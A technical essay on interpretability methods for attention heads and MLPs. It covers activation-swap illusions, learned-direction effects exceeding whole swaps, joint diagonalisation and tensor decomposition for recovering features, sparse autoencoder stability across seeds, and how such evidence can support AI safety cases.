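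A swap can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a small network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

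Running the network on x = 1 gives the hidden layer (1, 0, 1). Replacing its part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the corresponding part from a run on x = 5 changes the hidden layer to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. It has the same effect on the output as changing the input to 5, although the direction leaves out the only unit that normally carries the signal.

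The same can happen in an attention head. Suppose every query is (0, 1) and each matched key differs from its mismatched key by (1, 0). Swapping whole keys changes no score, but swapping only their components along (1, 1)/√2 raises the score by ½. Here ΔC has a single non-zero singular value, and its singular vectors u and v are perpendicular. Swapping along v = (1, 0) correctly shows no effect, but a search for the direction with the largest effect would choose (1, 1)/√2.

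Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the gift task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as intended. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched once in an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

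| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the component that the next relevant weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the component that the output weights ignore, and swapping the entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, so they concluded that the direction was an illusion. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, so they accepted that direction as faithful. They also found the illusion with 100-dimensional subspaces, and they could still find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

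They acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two real mechanisms that normally cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also dispute the evidence, because the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in preference can mean little, since moving a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues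 had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test to (0, 0, 1), a direction in the small network that everyone agrees is faithful. They calculate that it keeps only 20 per cent of its effect when they restrict it to the component that the output weights read, but they leave that component at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40 per cent. Makelov and colleagues rescale the component to length one. Both directions then keep their full effect, because their components both lie along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, but with rescaling it fails because it gives the same result for both directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where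 the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and different directions usually have different readable components.

### Learned directions that outdo the whole activation

The residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the entire activation that contains it (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens and shows that it is common.

Let Δ be the difference between two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Swapping along a unit vector d changes the output by approximately (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these changes add up to wᵀΔ, the approximate effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1),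 the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21.

For one attention head's score, w is the query, and the formula is exact because the score is linear in the key. The average effect along d over prompts is again dᵀΔCd, and the average effect of the whole swap is the trace of ΔC.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the whole activation in 14 language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first tested the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on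 the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the median difference was 3 per cent. Since only the training objective had changed, most of the excess came from the objective.

At 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input. But some differences were large. In one movie review, swapping the whole activation at a verb had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping only the DAS direction had 86 per cent. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed nearly all of the DAS effect, so the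 DAS swap worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

They also tested for confounding. Some of the grammar tasks changed the noun itself as well as its number, for instance from "minister" to "senators". If changing the noun pushed the output the other way, the whole swap would look weak. But the excess remained in new pairs that changed only the number, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. The excess in the gift task also remained with new names and sentence templates, so testing on new prompts is not enough to rule it out.

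The size of an effect alone can't settle the dispute about illusions, because in the small copying network the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not decide whether an excess is an illusion or a hidden ability of the network, and they use the whole swap to measure how much the network itself produces. The whole swap would miss an effect that requires three or more parts of the sentence together, and the experiments concern residual-stream activations, not keys.

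The SVD of ΔC doesn't select directions by their effect on the output, so it avoids the selection bias that inflates DAS results. But a researcher who tried many ranks, heads or components and kept whichever changed attention most would introduce a similar bias.

### Tests that separate use from correlation

A researcher can distinguish the chosen feature from a shared property by varying the two independently. Suppose an attention head gives matching keys a score of 5 and all others a score of 1.

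| The key matches the query in | Score if the head uses the feature | Score if the head uses the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and topic | 5 | 5 |
| Feature only | 5 | 1 |
| Topic only | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. Exchanging the subspace components of these two kinds of key then tests the subspace itself. If the head uses the feature and the subspace represents it, the key that matches only in topic should now get the high score.

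A researcher can next compare the effects of swapping the subspace part of the key, the rest of the key, and the entire key. For a single head's score, the first two effects add up to the third. If the head chooses between the tokens mainly through the subspace, the first effect should be close to the third, and the second close to zero. In the example with queries of (0, 1), the effects are ½, −½ and 0, which shows that the diagonal direction is a bad choice. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a similar comparison wherever someone reports a learned effect, as well as repeating the swap with later attention held fixed. Their procedure takes at most five runs of the model per test pair.

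This comparison would miss the illusion in the copying network, where the direction has the same effect as the whole. The illusion can be detected there because the swap sets the second hidden unit to 2, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps often produce unnatural activations. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found unnatural activations with DAS, swaps along mean differences and sparse autoencoders.

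An unnatural activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the unnatural part has no effect on later computation, but it can mislead if that part activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. For an attention head, the swapped keys should stay within their natural range along the directions in which queries vary or have a large mean. Grant and colleagues also reduced departures from natural activations by penalizing them when training the swap.

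An interaction also needs evidence from the query side, which Oh and Demberg's cancellation test provides.

Testing individual directions requires a prediction that would fail for other directions in the same subspace. For example, if one axis represents an object's colour and another its shape, swapping along the first should redirect attention between objects that differ only in colour, but not between objects that differ only in shape. The researcher should then repeat the test with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. If the rotated axes separate colour from shape equally well, the experiment supports the subspace but not the two directions.

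## Extra information that makes individual features recoverable

The SVD selects among mixtures of features by requiring perpendicular directions. A researcher can avoid that requirement by using other information, such as a second data set, the shape of the features' distribution, a third dimension in the array, or sparsity, but each of these requires its own assumption.

### Two data sets with different strengths

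Return to the two features a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with the same directions in query space and key space. In one set of prompts, both have strength 1. In another, the first has strength 2:

C₁ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64);
C₂ = 2a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ, with rows (2.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

The SVD of either matrix returns mixtures of the features. But the product C₂C₁⁻¹ has rows (2, −0.75) and (0, 1), and its eigenvectors are exactly a₁ and a₂, with eigenvalues 2 and 1.

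The general calculation is short. Let the columns of A be the query features and those of B the key features, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices of strengths. If C₁ = AD₁Bᵀ and C₂ = AD₂Bᵀ, then

C₂C₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The query features are the eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of that feature's two strengths. The same calculation on the transposed matrices gives the key features, and a query feature and a key feature belong together if their eigenvalues are equal. If there are fewer features than dimensions, the researcher first restricts both matrices to the subspaces they share. This method is called joint diagonalisation, and it is also how CCA recovered these two features earlier, using the covariances within each side as the extra matrices.

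The result also holds in equivalent coordinates, because C₂C₁⁻¹ transforms in the same way as ΔC. The eigenvalues stay the same, and the eigenvectors are the same query features in the new coordinates.

Economists use the same idea to separate supply from demand. Price and quantity data mix the two, and many pairs of curves fit equally well. If demand becomes more volatile while supply doesn't, the extra variation lies along the supply curve and reveals its slope. *Identification through Heteroskedasticity in One Lemma* (Milunovich, 2026) shows that covariance matrices identify a shock's effects, up to sign and order, if and only if no other shock's variance changes in the same proportion. Shocks whose variances change in the same proportion stay mixed with one another, but they don't prevent the data from identifying the others. Milunovich cites an oil-market model in which a change in volatility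 in October 1987 identified only one of three shocks.

Recovering individual features from cross-covariances requires the features to have different strength ratios. If both features' strengths double from C₁ to C₂, then C₂C₁⁻¹ is twice the identity, and every direction is an eigenvector. As *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (2024) points out for economic time series, two covariance matrices can differ and still leave the answer undetermined. The remaining freedom is larger here than in Milunovich's setting, because features with the same ratio can mix through any invertible matrix, as they can in a single cross-covariance matrix.

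Joint diagonalisation also assumes that the features have the same directions in both data sets and that each query feature covaries only with its own partner. Suppose that in the second data set each of the two query features also has a covariance of 0.2 with the other's partner. The eigenvectors are then 8 degrees from a₁ and 10 degrees from a₂, and the error can't be detected from the two matrices. Two r × r matrices contain 2r² numbers, exactly as many as are needed to specify the features and their strengths, so almost any two matrices fit. Some pairs fit only with complex eigenvectors, which do reveal the failure.

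A third data set provides a test because it adds r² numbers but only r unknown strengths, so A⁻¹C₃B⁻ᵀ should be diagonal. For an attention head, the data sets might be recipes, legal documents and fiction. The researcher doesn't need to know the features in advance, but does need to find texts that change their strengths unequally.

Sampling error matters most when the ratios are close. Errors of 0.02 in the same cross terms rotate the recovered features by less than 1 degree when the ratios are 2 and 1, but by 13 and 20 degrees when they are 1.05 and 1. Parra and Sajda (2003), in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, give a two-line program for a version of this method and warn that it is not robust to estimation errors, because it has no more equations than unknowns. The problem grows with the number of features. For randomly drawn strengths, two matrices and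 a large number r of features, Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*, expect small errors to grow more than 4r²-fold at least about 5 per cent of the time. For 100 features, that is a factor of 40,000. Very large factors become less likely as the number of matrices rises, so fitting many data sets together is better than relying on two.

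### Strengths that do not follow a bell curve

One data set can be enough if the features' strengths are not Gaussian. Podosinnikova and colleagues keep the form of the earlier probabilistic CCA model,

q = Az + e,  k = Bz + f,

with its independent strengths and noise, but allow at most one entry of z to be Gaussian. If A and B each have linearly independent columns, they are then unique up to scale and order, and their columns stay correctly paired.

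The Gaussian case is special because two independent Gaussian strengths with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Two independent strengths of +1 or −1 form the corners of a square. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so we can't use a covariance matrix to tell them from the originals. But they aren't independent, because whenever the sum is 2, the difference is 0.

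One of the paper's estimation methods gets several sets of covariances from one data set by giving each observation an exponential weight, such as e^(tᵀq) for a chosen vector t, and recomputing the covariances with different weightings. Since the features are independent, the weighting changes each feature's variance separately and leaves its direction unchanged. For example, weighting a ±1 feature z by e^z reduces its variance from 1 to 0.42. The resulting matrices contain the same features at different strengths and can be jointly diagonalised. A Gaussian variable keeps the same variance under this weighting, so the method can't separate two Gaussian features.

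Network features are probably far from Gaussian, since most are absent from most tokens. The assumption that they are independent is much harder to defend, because related features often occur together. The theorem also requires that there be no more features than the head has dimensions. A researcher can partly check the model by testing whether the recovered features diagonalise matrices computed with additional weightings of the token pairs. If the weights are very uneven, only a few token pairs influence these matrices, which makes them noisy.

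When feature strengths are Gaussian, the information needed to recover individual features has to come from outside their distribution. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of observed variables that each hidden variable affects. If an object's position affects one set and its colour another, any mixture of the two affects both sets. The method starts from a representation that is correct up to a rotation and chooses the rotation in which the observed variables have the fewest dependencies on the hidden ones. The paper proves that this recovers each hidden variable up to sign and order, provided that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same observed variables. The proof also excludes cases where the effects of several hidden variables on one observed variable cancel in some fixed combination. Linear effects always cancel in this way when two hidden variables affect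 the same observed variable. An attention score is linear in the key for a fixed query, so the theorem doesn't cover two key features that contribute to the same score.

### Arrays with a third dimension

Stacking several cross-covariance matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with a query dimension, a key dimension and a data-set dimension. Its canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition is

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + a_r⊗b_r⊗c_r,

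where cᵢ lists the strengths of pair i in the different data sets, and each entry of a⊗b⊗c is a product of one entry from each vector.

Joseph Kruskal's condition shows when this decomposition is unique. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Let k_A, k_B and k_C be the Kruskal ranks of the matrices with columns aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. In the form that Beltrán and colleagues give, the r terms are unique if all three ranks exceed 1 and

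k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2.

In the example with strengths (1, 1) in the first data set and (2, 1) in the second, the strength columns are (1, 2) and (1, 1). All three Kruskal ranks are 2, so they sum to 6, the minimum the condition requires. If both strengths double instead, both columns are (1, 2), so k_C is 1 and the condition fails. It also fails for a single matrix, because with only one data set each cᵢ is a single number, and any two numbers are proportional.

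Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) notes. It can hold even when features outnumber dimensions. In a 128-dimensional head, it allows up to 254 pairs if every set of 128 query features and every set of 128 key features is linearly independent, and the strengths vary enough across at least as many data sets as there are pairs. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) reviews stronger results, under which a typical n × n × n array can have a unique decomposition with up to roughly n²/3 terms.

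The weights of a bilinear MLP layer give such an array because the layer has many outputs. If pₐ lists the weights from neuron a to the outputs, the layer's tensor is the sum of the terms pₐ⊗lₐ⊗rₐ, with lₐ and rₐ as before. *CP-MLPs* (2026) uses this one-term-per-channel form for a wider class of multiplicative layers. The extra outputs can resolve the earlier ambiguity between ab + cd and (a + c)b + c(d − b), which are equal. If a second output is 2ab + cd, no weighted sum of (a + c)b and c(d − b) equals it, so the alternative pairing cannot produce both outputs.

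But, as with the matrix for a single output, only the symmetric part of the tensor affects the layer's behaviour. In this part, each neuron contributes two terms with the same pₐ. These equal columns make the Kruskal rank 1, so the condition fails as stated, and the analyst needs a uniqueness result for whole blocks of terms. Even if the decomposition with one block per neuron is unique, its blocks are just the neurons, which needn't be meaningful features. To find fewer or simpler components, the analyst has to accept an approximation or add another preference, such as sparsity.

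A single attention head's Ω is a matrix, so it has no third dimension. Stacking the matrices of several heads adds a third dimension if the heads share feature pairs but weight them differently. If only one head uses two of the pairs, their strength columns are proportional and the pairs stay mixed. With position-dependent rotations, Ω changes with the distance between tokens, so stacking it across distances also gives a three-dimensional array. But when each plane rotates at a different speed, the array's unique decomposition separates the rotation planes, which don't depend on the features the head has learned.

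Computing the decomposition is difficult too. Jennrich's algorithm, the classic method, forms two random weighted sums of the array's slices and applies the eigenvector calculation above. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) explains that it works only when there are no more terms than rows or columns in a slice. It therefore can't use the room for extra features. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives a guarantee for noiseless data but says the plain version is not very robust to errors.

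With noisy data, the researcher must also choose the number of terms. According to Tarasov and colleagues, finding the true number is NP-hard, so people choose it by rules of thumb, and a best approximation with the chosen number may not exist. *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach* (2025) shows that a standard fitting algorithm can return different components on every run if the uniqueness conditions fail. The Tucker decomposition is easier to compute, but Borsoi and colleagues point out that it is not unique.

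### Sparse dictionaries for queries and keys

Sparsity can separate features that rarely occur together. Suppose most tokens contain a₁ or a₂ but not both. A dictionary of a₁ and a₂ describes each of these tokens with one active entry. A dictionary of the perpendicular mixtures along (2, 1) and (1, −2) needs two active entries, since a₁ equals 0.89 times the first unit vector plus 0.45 times the second. A method that minimizes the number of active entries will choose the features, even though they are 53 degrees apart rather than perpendicular. If a₁ and a₂ always occur together with equal strength, it will choose one entry along (2, 1) instead.

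Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply this preference to activations. For attention, the researcher also needs to know which query features interact with which key features. Lee and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Wynroe and Sharkey that learns a sparse mask over these interactions. The method trains one sparse dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the activations, so the dictionaries don't need to represent variation that doesn't affect the pattern. It then lists the interaction strength between each query entry and each key entry and learns which pairs it can delete.

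In GPT-2 small, the mask deleted more than 99.9 per cent of the possible pairs, but most of these involved dictionary entries that never became active. Among active entries, it deleted 80 to 90 per cent of the pairs. The remaining pairs are still sparse, but that doesn't show that another training run would keep the same ones.

Kamath and colleagues broke attention scores down into contributions from pairs of ordinary SAE features, plus terms for a bias and for the SAEs' reconstruction error. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, and "red" had the opposite effect. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", which is good causal evidence that the features matter to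 those heads.

The terms add up exactly to the score, but their number and size depend on the dictionary. Suppose Ω has rows (5, 0) and (0, 1), and both activations are (1, 1), so the unscaled score is 6. A dictionary with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives two interactions, of sizes 5 and 1, while one that contains (1, 1)/√2 gives a single interaction of size 6.

A large term may also have little effect on attention, because other tokens can have even larger scores. To account for this, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which computes the score of every pair of features directly from the weights, adds measures that compare keys after the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Reconstruction errors can also hide part of the explanation, and they prevented the team from tracing how the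 model had recognised the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War.

### How far separately trained dictionaries agree

If sparsity made the features identifiable in practice, SAEs trained from different random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, once by encoder directions (which detect features) and once by decoder directions (which write them back). They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

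In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. In an SAE for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

The threshold is generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Yet its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1. A clear description is therefore little evidence that another run would find the same feature.

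In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, layers and matching rules differ.

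The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for their lower activity, still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8 per cent.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

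| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK (keeps the largest activations) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the denser TopK SAE and had a third as many unstable features. As with PLS in small samples, greater stability doesn't prove that the directions are correct.

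The unstable features of one SAE didn't reappear individually in another, but the leading directions of the space they spanned explained the other SAE's unstable features almost as well as its own leading directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often choose different directions within a shared subspace. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time.

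The synthetic model shows that rotation ambiguity can produce this pattern, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65 per cent), compared with about 80 per cent for stable features. Even a random subspace of 480 dimensions contains 62 per cent of a vector's squared length on average, so substantial overlap is unsurprising.

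Stability across seeds distinguished a trained network from a random one. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could produce features with convincing automatic descriptions, but few of those features reappeared across seeds.

The comparison must be between individual features, because two dictionaries can agree as a whole without sharing entries. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) found that bilinear autoencoders with different seeds were over 99 per cent similar, but they compared the complete reconstruction maps, which can stay the same even when the entries mix.

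An interaction is reproducible only if the features on both sides are. If 30 per cent of query features and 30 per cent of key features reappear in another dictionary, independently of each other, only 9 per cent of the pairs will reappear. Strong interactions may reappear more often, since stable features carry more of the signal. A researcher can check this by repeating the attribution with several dictionaries and reporting the pairs that recur. For pairs that do not recur, reporting the total contribution of their group of features to the score is safer, because that total stays the same if the features mix only with others in the group.

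## What this evidence can support in a safety case

The value of an interpretability finding in a safety case depends on the claim it has to support. If a subspace of an attention head's keys reliably carries a feature, a developer can build a monitor on that subspace. The same finding gives little support to the claim that the head doesn't use some other feature, because the head could use it in a way the analysis missed.

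### What safety engineers expect of evidence

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

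A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues object to one published template because it offers no such argument between its evidence and the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A developer who submitted singular vectors as proof of features would leave the same gap. To fill it, the developer would have to justify the assumptions, for example that the features are perpendicular or that the contrast changed nothing else.

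Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers call a system safe because they tested it before release and found no problem. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but the argument for an engine's safety rests mostly on decisions made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from a system's whole life, from early development to retirement. For interpretability, this would mean repeating an analysis whenever further training changes the weights. It could also mean designing models that are easier to analyse. For instance, normalising queries and keys without learned gains would remove much of the freedom in coordinates that makes the singular values of ΔC hard to interpret.

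In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases from deployment to training. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a news summary of the guidelines, lists three technical subjects that the documentation must cover: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone must also look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The summary mentions no requirement for interpretability, though it may have omitted one. The closest item is that, after a serious misalignment incident, researchers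 should look for the cause with targeted ablation or resampling experiments on the training process. These experiments are causal, but they don't require anyone to identify features inside the model.

### A claim that a head does not use a feature

Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications, and the developer wants to claim that a particular attention head does not use the applicant's nationality to determine which sentences it attends to. This is hard to support even for one head, and if it is true, nationality could still affect the summary through another part of the model. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers.

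The developer first needs a complete list of the interactions that involve nationality. Split each activation into the part that represents nationality and the rest, so that x = x_F + x_R and y = y_F + y_R. The unscaled score is then

xᵀΩy = x_FᵀΩy_F + x_FᵀΩy_R + x_RᵀΩy_F + x_RᵀΩy_R.

Nationality appears in the first three terms. A contrast between keys that match the query's nationality and keys that don't is designed to find the first term. It could miss the second, in which nationality in the query interacts with a different feature in the key, such as "foreign bank account". It could also miss the third, in which a mention of nationality in the key attracts attention whatever the query contains. The claim requires the three terms to have the same sum for every token the head could attend to, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax.

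The weights can help with this. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of x that represents nationality. For any two candidate tokens y and y′,

|x_FᵀΩ(y − y′)| ≤ ‖x_F‖ · ‖VᵀΩ‖ · ‖y − y′‖,

where ‖VᵀΩ‖ is the largest singular value of VᵀΩ. If VᵀΩ is zero, this part of the receiving token can't affect the head's attention on any input, including inputs that nobody tested. (With position-dependent rotations, it must be zero at every distance between the tokens.) A similar bound applies to the key side.

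The bound will rarely be zero. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations and 128-dimensional heads, a random direction has on average 3 per cent of its squared length in the subspace that the queries read. Even a small ‖VᵀΩ‖ may not be enough. If ‖x_F‖ is 10, ‖VᵀΩ‖ is 0.05 and ‖y − y′‖ is 50, the bound is 25, or 2.2 logits after dividing by √128. A change of 2.2 logits would multiply the ratio of attention between two tokens by nine. The true effect may be far smaller, but the developer would have to measure it.

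The bound also assumes that V contains every direction that represents nationality. If nationality has a single direction f and the estimate of it is 30 degrees off, removing the estimated direction leaves half of f's length behind. The 99 per cent rule can also omit a component a tenth as strong as the main one. This matters little for a claim that the head represents nationality, but it matters more for a claim that the head does not use nationality, because the head could be using the omitted component.

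A causal test can partly make up for this. The developer can change only the nationality in an application and compare the head's attention before and after. This tests every route by which nationality could reach the head, including representations that the analysis missed. Swapping only the part of the activations in the recovered subspace shows how much of any effect passes through that subspace. Measuring the head's attention is more reliable than measuring the model's final answer, because other heads can compensate when one is disabled.

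A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is acceptably small, because a small or noisy experiment could give the same result even if the effect were large. The developer should choose the largest acceptable effect beforehand, such as 0.1 logits, and show that the confidence interval lies within that limit.

The last requirement is that the tests cover the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose the effect stays within the limit in all of 3,000 applications, drawn at random from those the bank receives. If the true rate of exceptions were 0.1 per cent, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that exceptions make up less than 0.1 per cent of applications, which allows up to 1,000 in a million. If the test applications were all in English and the bank also accepts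 Spanish ones, the calculation gives no limit for the Spanish ones.

These experiments could support a narrower claim: "In applications like those tested, changing the applicant's nationality changed this head's attention by less than 0.1 logits at least 99.9 per cent of the time." This claim doesn't depend on having found the right features, and most of its support comes from the experiment on the text rather than the decomposition.

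### Finding a feature and failing to find one

It is much easier to support the claim that "this subspace of the head's keys carries nationality." The developer needs one subspace and evidence that it predicts nationality on new applications. The claim remains true if other subspaces also carry nationality, or if another analyst chooses different directions within the same subspace. To claim that the head uses this subspace, the developer also needs a successful swap, but still doesn't need a complete list of interactions.

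Failing to find a feature is usually weaker evidence than finding one because detection methods miss some features. Suppose a method detects 30 per cent of the interactions that heads use, and reports an interaction in 5 per cent of the cases where there is none. An analyst who starts out 50 per cent sure that a head uses nationality should be 86 per cent sure after a detection, and still 42 per cent sure after a null result.

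This asymmetry depends on both error rates. If the false alarm rate were also 30 per cent, which a weak baseline could produce, a detection would leave the probability at 50 per cent. If the method detected 95 per cent of real interactions and had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a null result would reduce the probability to 5 per cent. A null result can therefore be strong evidence, but only if the developer has shown that the method would probably have found a real interaction. The earlier test with artificial interactions can show this. In the earlier example with 3,000 samples, CCA couldn't detect correlations below about 0.21, so a null result wouldn't exclude them.

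Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about circuits, the sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They argue that researchers should have causal grounds for leaving a component out of an explanation. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit doesn't provide such grounds, because it can drop a component that the network uses if another component could replace it.

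### How much explanations vary

An exhaustive search can find many explanations that fit the same network. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that behaved like each algorithm's internal steps when the researchers swapped activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

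Widening the toy networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Real language models perform a huge number of tasks, so the counts from toy networks may not carry over to them.

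*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* looked for alternative circuits in language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the main character's father in *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character?" made the models prefer Simba. The study tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for this and similar questions. Among the questions where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. An auditor who judged one such subset safe would therefore have learned little about the others.

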